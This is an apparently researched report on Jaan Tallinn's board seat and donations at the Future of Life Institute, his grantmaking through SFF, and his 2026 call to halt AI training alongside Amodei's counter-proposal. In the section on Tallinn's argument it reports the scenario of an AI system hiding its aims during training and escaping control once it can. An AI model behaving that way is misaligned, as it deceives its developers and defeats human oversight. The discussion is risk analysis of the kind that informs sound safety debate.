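# Jaan Tallinn at the Future of Life Institute: board seat, money and views on AI risk

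## Who Jaan Tallinn is and what the board seat involves

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, best known as a founding engineer of the internet-calling service Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa. He earned a physics degree from the University of Tartu in 1996, with a thesis on crossing interstellar distances by warping space-time, and co-founded Bluemoon, the developer of the computer game SkyRoads, according to the Faraday Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*. He later moved into investing and is a partner in Ambient Sound Investments. He is also a former investor director of the AI company DeepMind and an early investor in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Much of his giving goes to work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the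 philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and CSER's *Jaan Tallinn* currently lists him as a member of its advisory board.

### The institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns, makes grants and advises on policy to reduce extreme risks from technology, mainly AI but also biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Tallinn founded it in 2014 with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya (Victoria) Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to *Future of Life Institute*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

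FLI began as a very small organisation run by volunteers, with Krakovna coordinating them, according to its *About us* page. Its tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica collects in *Future Of Life Institute*, show income of $201,329 and spending of $22,410 in 2014. Before 2021, it never spent as much as $3 million in a year or paid any of its directors. Its best-known early work was a research grant programme with seed money from Elon Musk, a set of guidelines called the Asilomar AI Principles, and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons. This work cost little by the standards of today's AI policy groups.

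In 2014 an FLI director helped oversee a few volunteers. A very large gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, changed the organization's scale, and a director now helps oversee a grantmaking and lobbying operation. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists $46.2 million in spending for 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million for media and outreach. *Our people*, its staff page, lists 38 people, 20 of whom work on policy, with specialists for the European Union, the United Nations, US state governments and military AI. The current projects on FLI's home page include the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a public campaign.

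### The board and its powers

The five founders are also the five directors. Tegmark chairs the board, and Aguirre runs the organisation as president and chief executive. Tallinn holds no executive post and is the only one of the five never listed as an officer in the tax filings ProPublica has collected.

| Director | Office now | Offices in tax filings, 2014–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Chair | President throughout |
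| Anthony Aguirre | President and chief executive | Secretary or treasurer from 2020; executive director from 2022 |
| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Secretary | Treasurer to 2022, then secretary |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Member | Secretary to 2019 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Member | None |

FLI has never reported paying Tallinn either. Aguirre, by contrast, earned $474,839 from FLI in 2024, and Tegmark received $457,840 from a related organisation.

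A US nonprofit has no shareholders, so final authority over it normally rests with the board. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve the budget and are responsible for keeping the organisation to its charitable purpose. FLI is a Pennsylvania corporation, and under Pennsylvania law a nonprofit's affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board (Justia, *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes*, 2023). In practice, a board delegates nearly all daily work to staff but can overrule them.

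Donors can attach conditions to a gift, and a board must then honour them. According to the auditors' report in the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, no such conditions applied to any of FLI's net assets at the end of 2025, so management and the board could use all of them for any purpose within the institute's mission.

The board has a narrower role in policy, according to FLI. Staff teams develop the institute's positions, and the five directors make sure that these fit the mission. By that description, the board would be a check on positions that other people have written, though a mission as wide as steering technology away from extreme risks gives directors plenty of room to object. FLI also writes that Tallinn "takes part in decisions as one of five directors" and that no other donor, past or present, influences its positions. By writing "other", FLI accepts that Tallinn,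 who has given it money, has some influence on its positions, and it attributes that influence to his board seat.

Tallinn is one of FLI's five directors. Under Pennsylvania's default rule, a majority of directors must attend for a meeting to be valid, and a majority of those present and voting decides (Counsel Stack, *Pennsylvania Statutes*, 2026). FLI's bylaws could set a different rule. Under the default, a motion needs three votes if all five directors attend and vote, and two if only three do. Tallinn therefore needs the support of at least one other director, and usually two, to pass a motion, and he can't veto a decision that the others support. He can question the staff, argue his case, raise another director's possible conflict of interest, and cast the deciding vote when the others split evenly.

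The make-up of the board weakens Tallinn's voting position a little further. Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark hold all the offices and form a majority, and Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married to each other. Nothing public suggests that the three vote as a bloc, but if they agree, Tallinn and Krakovna cannot outvote them.

An unpaid director may, however, have more than a fifth of the vote on pay. FLI's rules bar anyone who draws a substantial part of their income from the institute from helping to set the pay of directors and senior staff. In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 in payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees, without naming either in the accounts. If the rule excludes both, at most three directors can vote on pay, and Tallinn is presumably one of them.

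### Related boards and other posts

FLI belongs to a group of organisations with overlapping directors, and Tallinn has also been a director of another of them, the Lightcone Foundation. Lightcone, a grantmaking body that dates from 2022, provided $45.2 million to FLI in 2025, almost all of the institute's income that year. Lightcone's 2022 tax return, republished on the nonprofit filings website Siviq, lists Tallinn as one of four directors, alongside Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark. The foundation held $147.7 million at the end of that year.

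On paper, Tallinn's seat at Lightcone may have mattered more than the one at FLI. FLI's board decides how to spend its money, but a funder that provides nearly all of that money can decide how much there is to spend, and Tallinn had one of the four votes at Lightcone. In its return, Lightcone counted only one of the four voting directors as independent. The return does not name that director, but it was very probably Tallinn, the only one of the four who drew no pay from FLI. The filing is four years old, so the board may have changed since.

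In 2022 Tallinn also sat on the four-member board of the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation whose purpose includes developing and supporting new institutions to steer technology. The foundation ended its first year with $25 million and had spent nothing, according to a second return on Siviq.

Outside this family, the biography in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn* gives three current posts as of August 2026:

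- a seat on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy nonprofit
- membership of the United Nations' AI advisory body
- a place on the board of sponsors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine behind the Doomsday Clock

The UN entry is probably out of date, because the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI finished its work with its final report in September 2024. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a speaker's page for the Singapore Conference on AI, lists the other two appointments as current in December 2023. That is weak confirmation, because the two biographies share most of their wording and probably come from the same original. FLI says two further appointments have ended, one to the European Commission's expert group on AI and one to the Estonian president's academic advisory board.

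These posts differ considerably in how much power they give Tallinn. His seat at the Center for AI Safety is a governing role in a second organisation that works on the same problem as FLI. The UN body could only advise. Sponsors of the *Bulletin* lend it their standing but do not run it. The posts all put Tallinn in contact with officials and scientists whom FLI also wants to persuade.

### What Tallinn is known to have done with the seat

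There is very little evidence of how Tallinn has used these formal powers. No minutes of FLI's board, and no record of a vote by Tallinn, appear to be public. Tallinn was a director when the board adopted the Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) on 24 February 2024, but whether Tallinn attended, or how Tallinn voted, is unknown. The policy requires the secretary to keep minutes, with names and votes, whenever a possible conflict comes before the board, but it does not require FLI to publish them. Few nonprofits publish their minutes, so the lack of public records is poor evidence that Tallinn has been either a passive director or a quietly controlling one.

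In its 2022 tax return, Lightcone estimated that Tallinn worked 0.1 hours a week for it and another 0.1 for all related organisations, a group that includes FLI. That is roughly five hours a year for each, about enough for a few short board meetings. The return lists 39 hours a week at related organisations for each of the other three directors. These figures are weak evidence because they are the filer's estimates, and the Future of Life Foundation's return for the same year lists zero hours for everyone, including its president. Still, they are consistent with Tallinn attending meetings and leaving the running of the institute to others.

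Such documents would not show informal influence. Tallinn has worked with the same four co-founders since 2014, and a colleague of that standing can settle a question by phone before it reaches a vote. That possibility is a reason for caution about the thin record, but it is not evidence of what has happened.

Tallinn's public appearances are much better documented, and they do not clearly separate Tallinn from the institute. FLI's press office handles Tallinn's media requests and speaking invitations. The 2023 Singapore conference billed Tallinn as "Co-Founder, Future of Life Institute" and mentioned the investments further down the page. *Will AI take over?*, a guest contribution for the London technology festival CogX, presents Tallinn as a founder of both Skype and FLI. An audience at such events could easily take Tallinn's opinions for the institute's, although being billed as a co-founder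 does not by itself give anyone authority to speak for the organisation.

FLI's work on the international AI summits, the series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, seems to be mainly a staff job. Bello (2024), a write-up of a talk with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes Imane Bello of FLI's staff as "in charge of the AI Safety Summits" for the institute. Before the fourth summit, in India in February 2026, FLI sent its proposals, *FLI AI Impact Summit Recommendations* (2026), to Prime Minister Narendra Modi and three other senior figures. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* (2023) includes FLI among the bodies confirmed for Bletchley, but it doesn't name individuals, so it doesn't show whether Tallinn attended.

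Tallinn took part in the Indian summit, joining a panel in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 with the secretary-general of the OECD, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, and a vice-president of the World Bank. FLI was one of the event's sponsors. The host introduced Tallinn as an AI investor, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of FLI, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). FLI had called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks) in a public statement the previous October, and the moderator then asked Tallinn how such a ban could work.

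In reply, Tallinn explained why "we did the superintelligence statement" and called FLI's 2023 open letter, which had asked for a six-month pause in AI training, "our original" letter. The use of "we" and "our" shows that Tallinn identifies with the institute's most contentious demand, and Tallinn was willing to defend this FLI campaign in front of ministers. The remark does not show whether Tallinn proposed the statement, approved it as a director or simply agreed with it afterwards.

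## How much of the institute's money came from Tallinn

Public records connect Tallinn to about $630,000 of FLI's money from grant rounds in 2019 and 2020, plus seed funding of unknown size. The $630,000 is a little under 5 percent of what FLI raised in its first seven years, and a tiny fraction of the cryptocurrency Vitalik Buterin gave in 2021. Tallinn's total could be higher, because US charities don't have to publish their donors' names, but FLI's accounts make a large gift from him very unlikely in most years since 2021.

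### Gifts before 2021

An early description of FLI, preserved in a Spanish government start-up directory, acknowledges seed funding from Tallinn and Matt Wage, a trader known for giving away much of his income, but gives no amounts. If the seed money arrived in 2014, it came to no more than FLI's income that year, about $200,000. FLI spent so little then that even a modest gift would have mattered.

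Other donors later provided much larger sums. In 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million for research grants on AI safety. The filings that ProPublica has collected show $2.1 million in contributions that year and $10.4 million from all donors over the four years to 2018, so either the money came in instalments or some of it never passed through FLI's own books. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, added $1,186,000 to the same research programme. It then gave at least four smaller grants for general costs between 2016 and 2020, totalling $626,000. The EA Forum's entry on FLI puts Open Philanthropy's total at $1.9 million, about three times what the records connect to Tallinn.

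The same entry credits $500,000 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a body that collects and assesses grant applications for a few donors, Tallinn chief among them. That figure is somewhat low. The grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund has six entries for FLI, which add up to $640,000:

| Round | Tallinn | SFF's own fund | Jed McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | – | $130,000 | – |
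| 2020, first half | $30,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 2020, second half | $347,000 | $23,000 | – |
| Total | $377,000 | $253,000 | $10,000 |

McCaleb is a cryptocurrency entrepreneur with no evident link to Tallinn's money. SFF's own fund, by contrast, began in 2019 with about $2 million that another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, had received from Tallinn. By the end of 2020 the fund had recommended about $2.9 million in grants, so it must have received more money, and the source of its later grants to FLI is less certain. The amount firmly attributable to Tallinn is therefore $377,000, or $630,000 if all of the fund's money was originally his.

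These gifts came when FLI was short of income. SFF recommended $510,000 for FLI in 2020, but FLI took in only $482,479 that year, so some of the money must have arrived later. If all of the $377,000 in Tallinn's name had arrived in 2020, it would have been more than three quarters of that year's income. The $630,000 is about 22 percent of FLI's income for 2019 and 2020 combined.

A donor with that share of a small budget can have real influence, especially one who also sits on the board. But FLI could have operated for some time without Tallinn's money, because it held $2.4 million in reserve at the end of 2020, about five years of spending at that year's rate. It could probably have replaced his donations too. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant to FLI, it said it thought FLI would be fairly likely to raise most or all of the money from other donors without the grant.

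### Buterin's gift and the endowment

Buterin's 2021 gift was far larger than any of these sums. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a conservative-run database of advocacy groups, gives the usually cited value of $665.8 million. The $500,000 usually credited to SFF is less than a thousandth of that.

The $665.8 million is the value of the cryptocurrency when FLI received it, and FLI never had that much to spend. It lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 show a further investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022. Since FLI owned very little else, nearly all of both losses must have come from Buterin's gift. Subtracting them leaves roughly $390 million, about 59 percent of the gift's original value. Tallinn's $630,000 is still less than a fifth of one percent of that.

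Most of the money then left FLI, which granted $372.7 million to other charities in 2022 and ended the year with $11.6 million. About half of the grant money went to two related organisations. Kindora, a database of funders, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation. It dates both grants to 2025, which can't be right, because they total about seven times what FLI granted that year. Cause IQ, another nonprofit database, records the $25.0 million as 2022 income for the Future of Life Foundation, and Lightcone was also established in 2022.

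FLI now funds its spending from this money. Its spending rose from about $17 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025, mostly because its grants to other charities roughly tripled. FLI says it did limited fundraising in 2025 and covered the gap from "funds functioning as an endowment", meaning money kept invested so that it can be spent over years. Those funds are not on FLI's balance sheet, which showed net assets of only $4.3 million at the end of 2025. They reach FLI as grants from Lightcone. FLI's 2024 entry in the German parliament's lobby register lists about €20.2 million from Lightcone out of €20.3 million in gifts, and its 2025 entry shows the same pattern.

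The endowment makes FLI independent of Tallinn's money for now, but perhaps not for long. Lightcone paid out about $66 million in 2024 and 2025, 45 percent of what it held at the end of 2022. Unless its investments have done very well or it has found other donors, it can't keep paying at the 2025 rate for many more years. FLI would then have to cut its spending or raise money again, and Tallinn, whose Anthropic stake alone is reported at about $18 billion, would be an obvious person to ask.

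### How much Tallinn could have given since 2021

FLI says Tallinn "has donated to FLI in the past", without giving amounts or dates. SFF has recommended nothing for FLI since 2020. A direct gift from Tallinn would not appear in SFF's list, but FLI's accounts put an upper limit on its size. The last column below shows that limit for each year, assuming Tallinn gave all the donations not otherwise accounted for.

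| Year | Contributions to FLI | Upper limit for Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | About $4.7 million |
| 2022 | $21,898 | $21,898 |
| 2023 | $4.87 million | $624,714, or more if the other $4.25 million was not a related-party transfer |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $85,000 |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $36,821 |

The 2021 limit is what remains after subtracting the usual valuation of Buterin's gift, and it would change if FLI booked the cryptocurrency at a different price. Part of the remainder may be SFF grants from 2020 that arrived late. The 2024 limit comes from an earlier version of FLI's finances page, which listed $85,000 in income from individual and new donors. The 2025 limit is all the income that did not come from Lightcone.

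Tallinn's share is hardest to determine for 2023. According to InfluenceWatch, FLI told the European Union's Transparency Register that its income was $624,714, including $600,000 from one individual. FLI's own accounts show $4,874,714 in contributions, exactly $4.25 million more. Such a round difference suggests that FLI left one or more transfers from a related organisation, most likely Lightcone, out of the EU figure, but FLI doesn't explain it in either document. The $600,000 could have come from Tallinn, but many of FLI's other supporters were also rich enough to give that much, and no public record identifies the donor. Counting it as Tallinn's would be a guess, and would nearly double the known total.

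It is also unclear how much, if anything, Tallinn gave FLI directly between 2015 and 2018. FLI raised $10.4 million in those years, but its filings don't name the donors. Musk's promise and Open Philanthropy's grants could account for nearly all of it, but only if most of Musk's money went through FLI.

### Tallinn's giving elsewhere

Tallinn gives far more to other organisations. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he pledged to give amounts tied to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from 2020 to 2024. For 2024 he had to give 20,000 times ether's lowest price of the year, which was $2,100, or $42 million in total.

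In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reports giving more than that, with $51 million in endpoint grants, which are grants counted when they reach the organisation that will do the work rather than an intermediary. A further $2 million went on administration and software. The $51 million is about 80 times the total the records connect to Tallinn at FLI. He has continued giving since the pledge ended, reporting over $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promising at least $10 million to that year's SFF round.

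The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.3 million in recommended grants, much more than the estimated $10 million to $20 million, with Tallinn as the only funder. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from others. The 2026 main round reached $63.6 million, against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million, with Moskovitz as a second funder. Its published grants add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including $9 million in matching pledges, and about $29 million from Moskovitz.

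### How the S-process divides the money

SFF divides the money by a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". It runs roughly as follows:

1. SFF gathers a group of assessors, whom it calls recommenders. There were twelve in 2025.
2. Each recommender estimates how much good a further dollar would do at each applicant. The estimate normally falls as the applicant receives more.
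3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
4. The funder makes similar estimates about the recommenders, in effect scoring how useful it would be to let each one direct a further dollar.
5. Software combines the two sets of estimates into a proposed grant for each applicant.
6. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose Tallinn has $300,000 to give, there are two recommenders, Ann and Ben, and two applicants, X and Y. The recommenders score each successive $100,000 like this:

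| Money to applicant | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| X, first $100,000 | 10 | 3 |
| X, second $100,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Y, first $100,000 | 6 | 9 |
| Y, second $100,000 | 2 | 5 |

Tallinn also scores the recommenders. He assigns 8 to letting Ann direct a first $100,000, 6 to a second and 3 to a third. For Ben, he assigns 7 to the first $100,000 and 4 to the second. The three highest scores are 8, 7 and 6, so Ann directs $200,000 and Ben directs $100,000. Ann gives $100,000 each to X and Y, and Ben gives $100,000 to Y, so X receives $100,000 and Y receives $200,000.

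If Tallinn loses confidence in Ben and lowers both of Ben's scores to 2, Ann directs the whole $300,000 and puts the last $100,000 into X, where it scores 4. X ends up with $200,000 and Y with $100,000. Tallinn has moved $100,000 from one applicant to the other without expressing a view about either.

Recommenders do much of the work of choosing grants. They read the applications and can support work outside Tallinn's published priorities, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says they sometimes do. But Tallinn sets the budget, decides how far to trust each recommender and has the final say on amounts. The weight he gives each recommender can matter a lot. In 2025 the three recommenders in a track on freedom directed $14.0 million, though SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The six in the main track directed $15.0 million, and the three in a track on fairness directed only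 $1.8 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, was recommended for $1.6 million, nearly all of it from the freedom track. It might have received very little if Tallinn had weighted the same recommenders differently.

### Whether grants to other groups buy more influence

FLI now has an endowment and Tallinn has a vote there, so another gift would add little to his influence over it. The same money makes a much bigger difference at smaller groups. SFF's list shows about $7.6 million from Tallinn to the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm since 2023, plus a matching pledge of $357,000. That is about twelve times the amount for FLI, and Tallinn also sits on the Center's board. In 2026 he also gave just over $1 million to PauseAI, a protest movement that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. This is more than all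 the money for FLI that the records connect to him.

Some recipients of Tallinn's money are close to FLI. In 2023 he gave $223,000 to the research group at MIT run by Max Tegmark, FLI's chair. In 2026 he gave $16,000 to the Windfall Trust, whose board includes Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive. The Future Society, an AI policy group that InfluenceWatch lists among FLI's main collaborators, has received $700,000 from Tallinn over six rounds and a matching pledge of $150,000. Its 2023 budget was about €2 million, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. Tallinn's $336,000 in 2025 would cover roughly 15 percent of a budget that size. FLI was the group's second-largest listed donor in 2023.

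These grants probably give Tallinn more influence over the AI safety field than gifts to FLI could. An organisation that gets a large share of its budget from one person has a reason to avoid annoying him, even if he never asks for anything. But his influence is limited, because most of the grants are for general support, which recipients can spend as they choose, and the matching pledges give recipients a reason to find other donors. There is no sign that Tallinn's grants to FLI's partners have changed any of FLI's positions, though they make it more likely that FLI has well-funded allies when it campaigns for something he also wants.

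FLI has also given its own money through SFF. It co-funded a 2023 round with Tallinn, giving about $1.5 million to four organisations, all of which he also funded. It gave another $1 million in a 2024 round for research on AI chips with built-in controls on their use. In total, FLI has given about $2.5 million through a process that Tallinn helped to establish, roughly four times what FLI has received through it. This suggests that FLI respects Tallinn's way of choosing grants, though it is not public whether he voted on FLI's decision to join.

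## Tallinn's case for halting AI training, and the replies to it

In early December 2026, Tallinn told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep control of AI. He called for a halt to training new models (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

News outlets have worded the condition differently. In Dina's account, extinction follows if AI escapes human control, while in International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026), it follows if governments don't regulate AI. The second prediction is much stronger because it assumes that unregulated companies will lose control. Tallinn seems to hold this stronger view, since he said that no government had realised what would happen "unless they do something about it". A subheading in The News International's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn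 warns AI could threaten humanity* (2026) gives a deadline of five years, but none of the article's quotations include that number.

### The argument

Tallinn's case has four steps:

1. AI increasingly helps to build AI, so its capabilities grow exponentially.
2. Nobody can yet ensure that people will control the systems that result.
3. No government has grasped what this will lead to.
4. Companies must therefore stop training new models, though people can go on using the existing ones.

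He explained the first two steps most fully in April 2023, in an interview with the podcaster Nathan Labenz that FLI reissued as its *Special*. He argued that anyone who delegates a decision gives up some control over the outcome, and that AI development is the most obvious job that people should not delegate to machines. Once AI systems can design their successors better than human researchers can, the most capable systems on the planet will appear without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. Growth would compound if each generation sped up work on the next, although it could still slow if good ideas became harder to find or researchers ran short of chips for experiments.

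Tallinn's doubts about control come from the way developers train AI. They select systems for their behaviour, but many different motives can produce the same good behaviour. In the worst case, a system detects that it is in training and behaves as its developers want until it can escape. Tallinn called the usual method "summon and tame": a company trains a huge model with little control over the result, then studies it and tries to make it safe. He thought this worked for weak models but might not work for long.

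He gave less argument for the step from losing control to extinction. He said that humans decide the planet's future because they are more capable than chimpanzees, and that more capable AI would take over that role. It might then, he said, take the solar system apart and rebuild it. That is one possible outcome of losing control, but not the only one.

The third step is too strong if taken literally. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. *Skype co-founder agrees that unregulated AI could destroy humanity* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's G20 presidency to push for mandatory risk disclosures. Tallinn told the BBC that governments were more aware of the problem, though "still like nowhere", and he praised the Trump administration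 for blocking the public release of an advanced Anthropic model. But none of these measures stops a company from training another advanced model. A ban on public release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research, which is what Tallinn most wants to interrupt.

Press reports of the interview give no length for the moratorium and no condition for ending it. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports Tallinn as saying that people could use the time to prepare more careful next steps. In 2023 he said that the risk need not fall to zero before training resumed, and he hoped for tests at every stage of a training run that would give some guarantee about the result. Leaving existing models in use poses a further difficulty, because researchers could use them to design better training methods during the halt, and capabilities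 might then jump when it ended.

### From research priorities to a moratorium

FLI didn't begin by asking anyone to stop. Its requests have become more restrictive over eleven years:

| Date | Event or text | Request | Tallinn's part | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference | More research on making AI safe and beneficial | FLI director | Musk's research grant programme |
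| January 2017 | Asilomar conference | 23 principles, including strict controls on self-improving AI | Spoke on a panel about superintelligence | California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 |
| March 2023 | Open letter | Six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Helped to produce it and signed it | Over 30,000 signatures, but no pause |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban on developing superintelligence | Defended it in New Delhi in 2026 | No international ban |
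| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | The same ban, plus off-switches and no autonomous self-improvement | None on record | Endorsements from unions, religious groups and campaigners |
| September 2026 | Aguirre's statement during the UN General Assembly | Licensing, liability and a halt to recursive self-improvement | None on record | FLI called for pressure on companies to limit self-improvement |

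The 2023 letter is the FLI text most clearly connected to Tallinn. By his account, it grew out of an FLI call on 21 March that year. Prominent writers had begun to voice alarm about AI, and people inside the leading companies were privately worried. FLI wanted each of them to know that the others were worried too. Tallinn said company leaders had already talked about slowing down at some point but had never named a date.

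The six-month figure appeared in some drafts and not in others. Tallinn said that one purpose of the pause was to gain confidence that a pause was possible at all. He also thought that if the proposal failed, it was better to have asked for a short pause, because people could always excuse the failure of an indefinite one. The size of the response surprised FLI. Tallinn said that tens of thousands of people signed in the first few days, which caused technical problems. He also discussed the call for a pause in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*.

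In the April interview he still thought there was a real chance that the letter would bring about a pause, but it didn't. One of the signatories, Elon Musk, later founded his own AI company, xAI, as the newspaper Dawn notes.

In 2025 FLI moved from asking for a fixed period to asking for a ban on superintelligence that would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. FLI named the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories. Tallinn was not among the names it highlighted, so the best evidence of his support is his use of "we" in New Delhi.

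There is less evidence linking Tallinn to the 2026 declaration. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates it to a meeting in New Orleans in January and lists FLI among the organisations that endorsed it, alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the protest movement PauseAI. Tallinn may well agree with it, but his board seat alone doesn't show that he signed it or helped write it.

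By December 2026 Tallinn was asking for more than FLI was. Aguirre's September demands would allow a company to train a new model if it could guarantee the model was safe and controllable, but Tallinn wants training to stop first.

### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed alternative a few days before the BBC interview. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

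Amodei is also worried about speed, and had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. He now wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also impose a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The waiting period is meant to slow the same feedback loop that Tallinn wants to break.

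The waits may be too short to help much. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this up, Lifland estimates, the delays would be about two and four weeks respectively. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland favours a pause. A rough calculation also gives a short delay. If six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, as the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), six 14-day waits would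 add up to 12 weeks.

A better argument against a halt is that safety researchers need the newest models, because some abilities, and the dangers that come with them, appear only there. In 2023 Tallinn called this a genuine dilemma and said that Anthropic's reasoning made a lot of sense. But he worried about how many generations of models a company could train this way before one went badly wrong. He also pointed to a large backlog of research that needed no new models, including a list of 200 open problems in understanding how AI systems work internally. The dilemma is probably less severe now, since a halt would leave researchers with far more capable models to study than they had in 2023.

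The objection that a halt would delay AI's benefits is harder to answer. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a long halt could mean many preventable deaths. Tallinn doesn't dispute AI's promise. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he compared humanity to a cancer patient with a poor prognosis but a wonderful future if the treatment works. A delay of a few years is justified if the risk of extinction is anywhere near his estimate, but it could do more harm than good if the risk is tiny.

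### The charge of hype and self-interest

Some critics see stark predictions about AI as advertising, and others think big developers want rules to protect their lead. The second criticism fits Tallinn's proposal quite well, because he owns a large stake in Anthropic, which could go on selling its existing models while nobody else could train a better one.

Tallinn's history is evidence against a purely commercial motive. He took up the cause in 2009, after reading the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and led Anthropic's first large funding round twelve years later. He is also asking for something that Anthropic's chief executive opposes and that would prevent the company from training its next product. But a moratorium could entrench the companies now in the lead, whatever its supporters intended, so a government that imposed one would need to address that risk. Neither charge is relevant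 to whether AI is about to take over AI research.

### How soon AI research could run without people

Tallinn's timing is open to doubt because his earlier estimates were very imprecise. In 2023 he put the risk of a catastrophe that ends all life at between 1 and 50 percent for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, and took the geometric mean, about 7 percent, as a single figure. He said such increases were arriving every 6 to 18 months, and that after another five or six humanity would be "more likely dead than not".

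That conclusion doesn't follow from the 7 percent figure. The chance of surviving six such steps is 0.93 to the sixth power, or about 65 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would pass 50 percent only after ten steps. Six steps would be enough at a risk of 11 percent per step, which is well within Tallinn's range but higher than the figure he chose.

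Humanity's survival since then is only weak evidence against his estimate. If each step carried a 7 percent risk, the chance of surviving three would be about 80 percent. At 50 percent it would be one in eight, so surviving three steps would make the top of his range less plausible.

However, it isn't clear that three steps have happened. Dina reports that an Anthropic co-founder said most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. Outside estimates for GPT-4, the leading model when Tallinn gave his numbers, are around 2 × 10^25. Most of the new models therefore used less than five times as much computing power, yet they are far more capable. Tallinn's 2023 measure is no longer a good gauge of how far AI has advanced. The comparison also supports his more recent emphasis on better methods, including those that AI helps to find, as a source of rapid progress.

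Amodei agrees with much of this. He writes that AI companies have used AI for years to write code and make their chips run more efficiently, but that AI systems cannot yet build their own successors, one after another, without people. He thinks this may soon be possible and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it. So the two men disagree less about timing than their proposals suggest. The 2026 evidence makes it plausible that AI research will be fully automated within a few years, but extinction in that time would also require control of AI to fail soon after automation.

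### Whether control methods can keep up

Amodei thinks that the risk from AI depends mostly on how carefully companies train, inspect and restrain their models, and that good choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Tallinn treated it that way in his 2023 estimate. He found a much stronger safety culture at Anthropic than at DeepMind, but thought such differences mattered less than the danger of the training itself.

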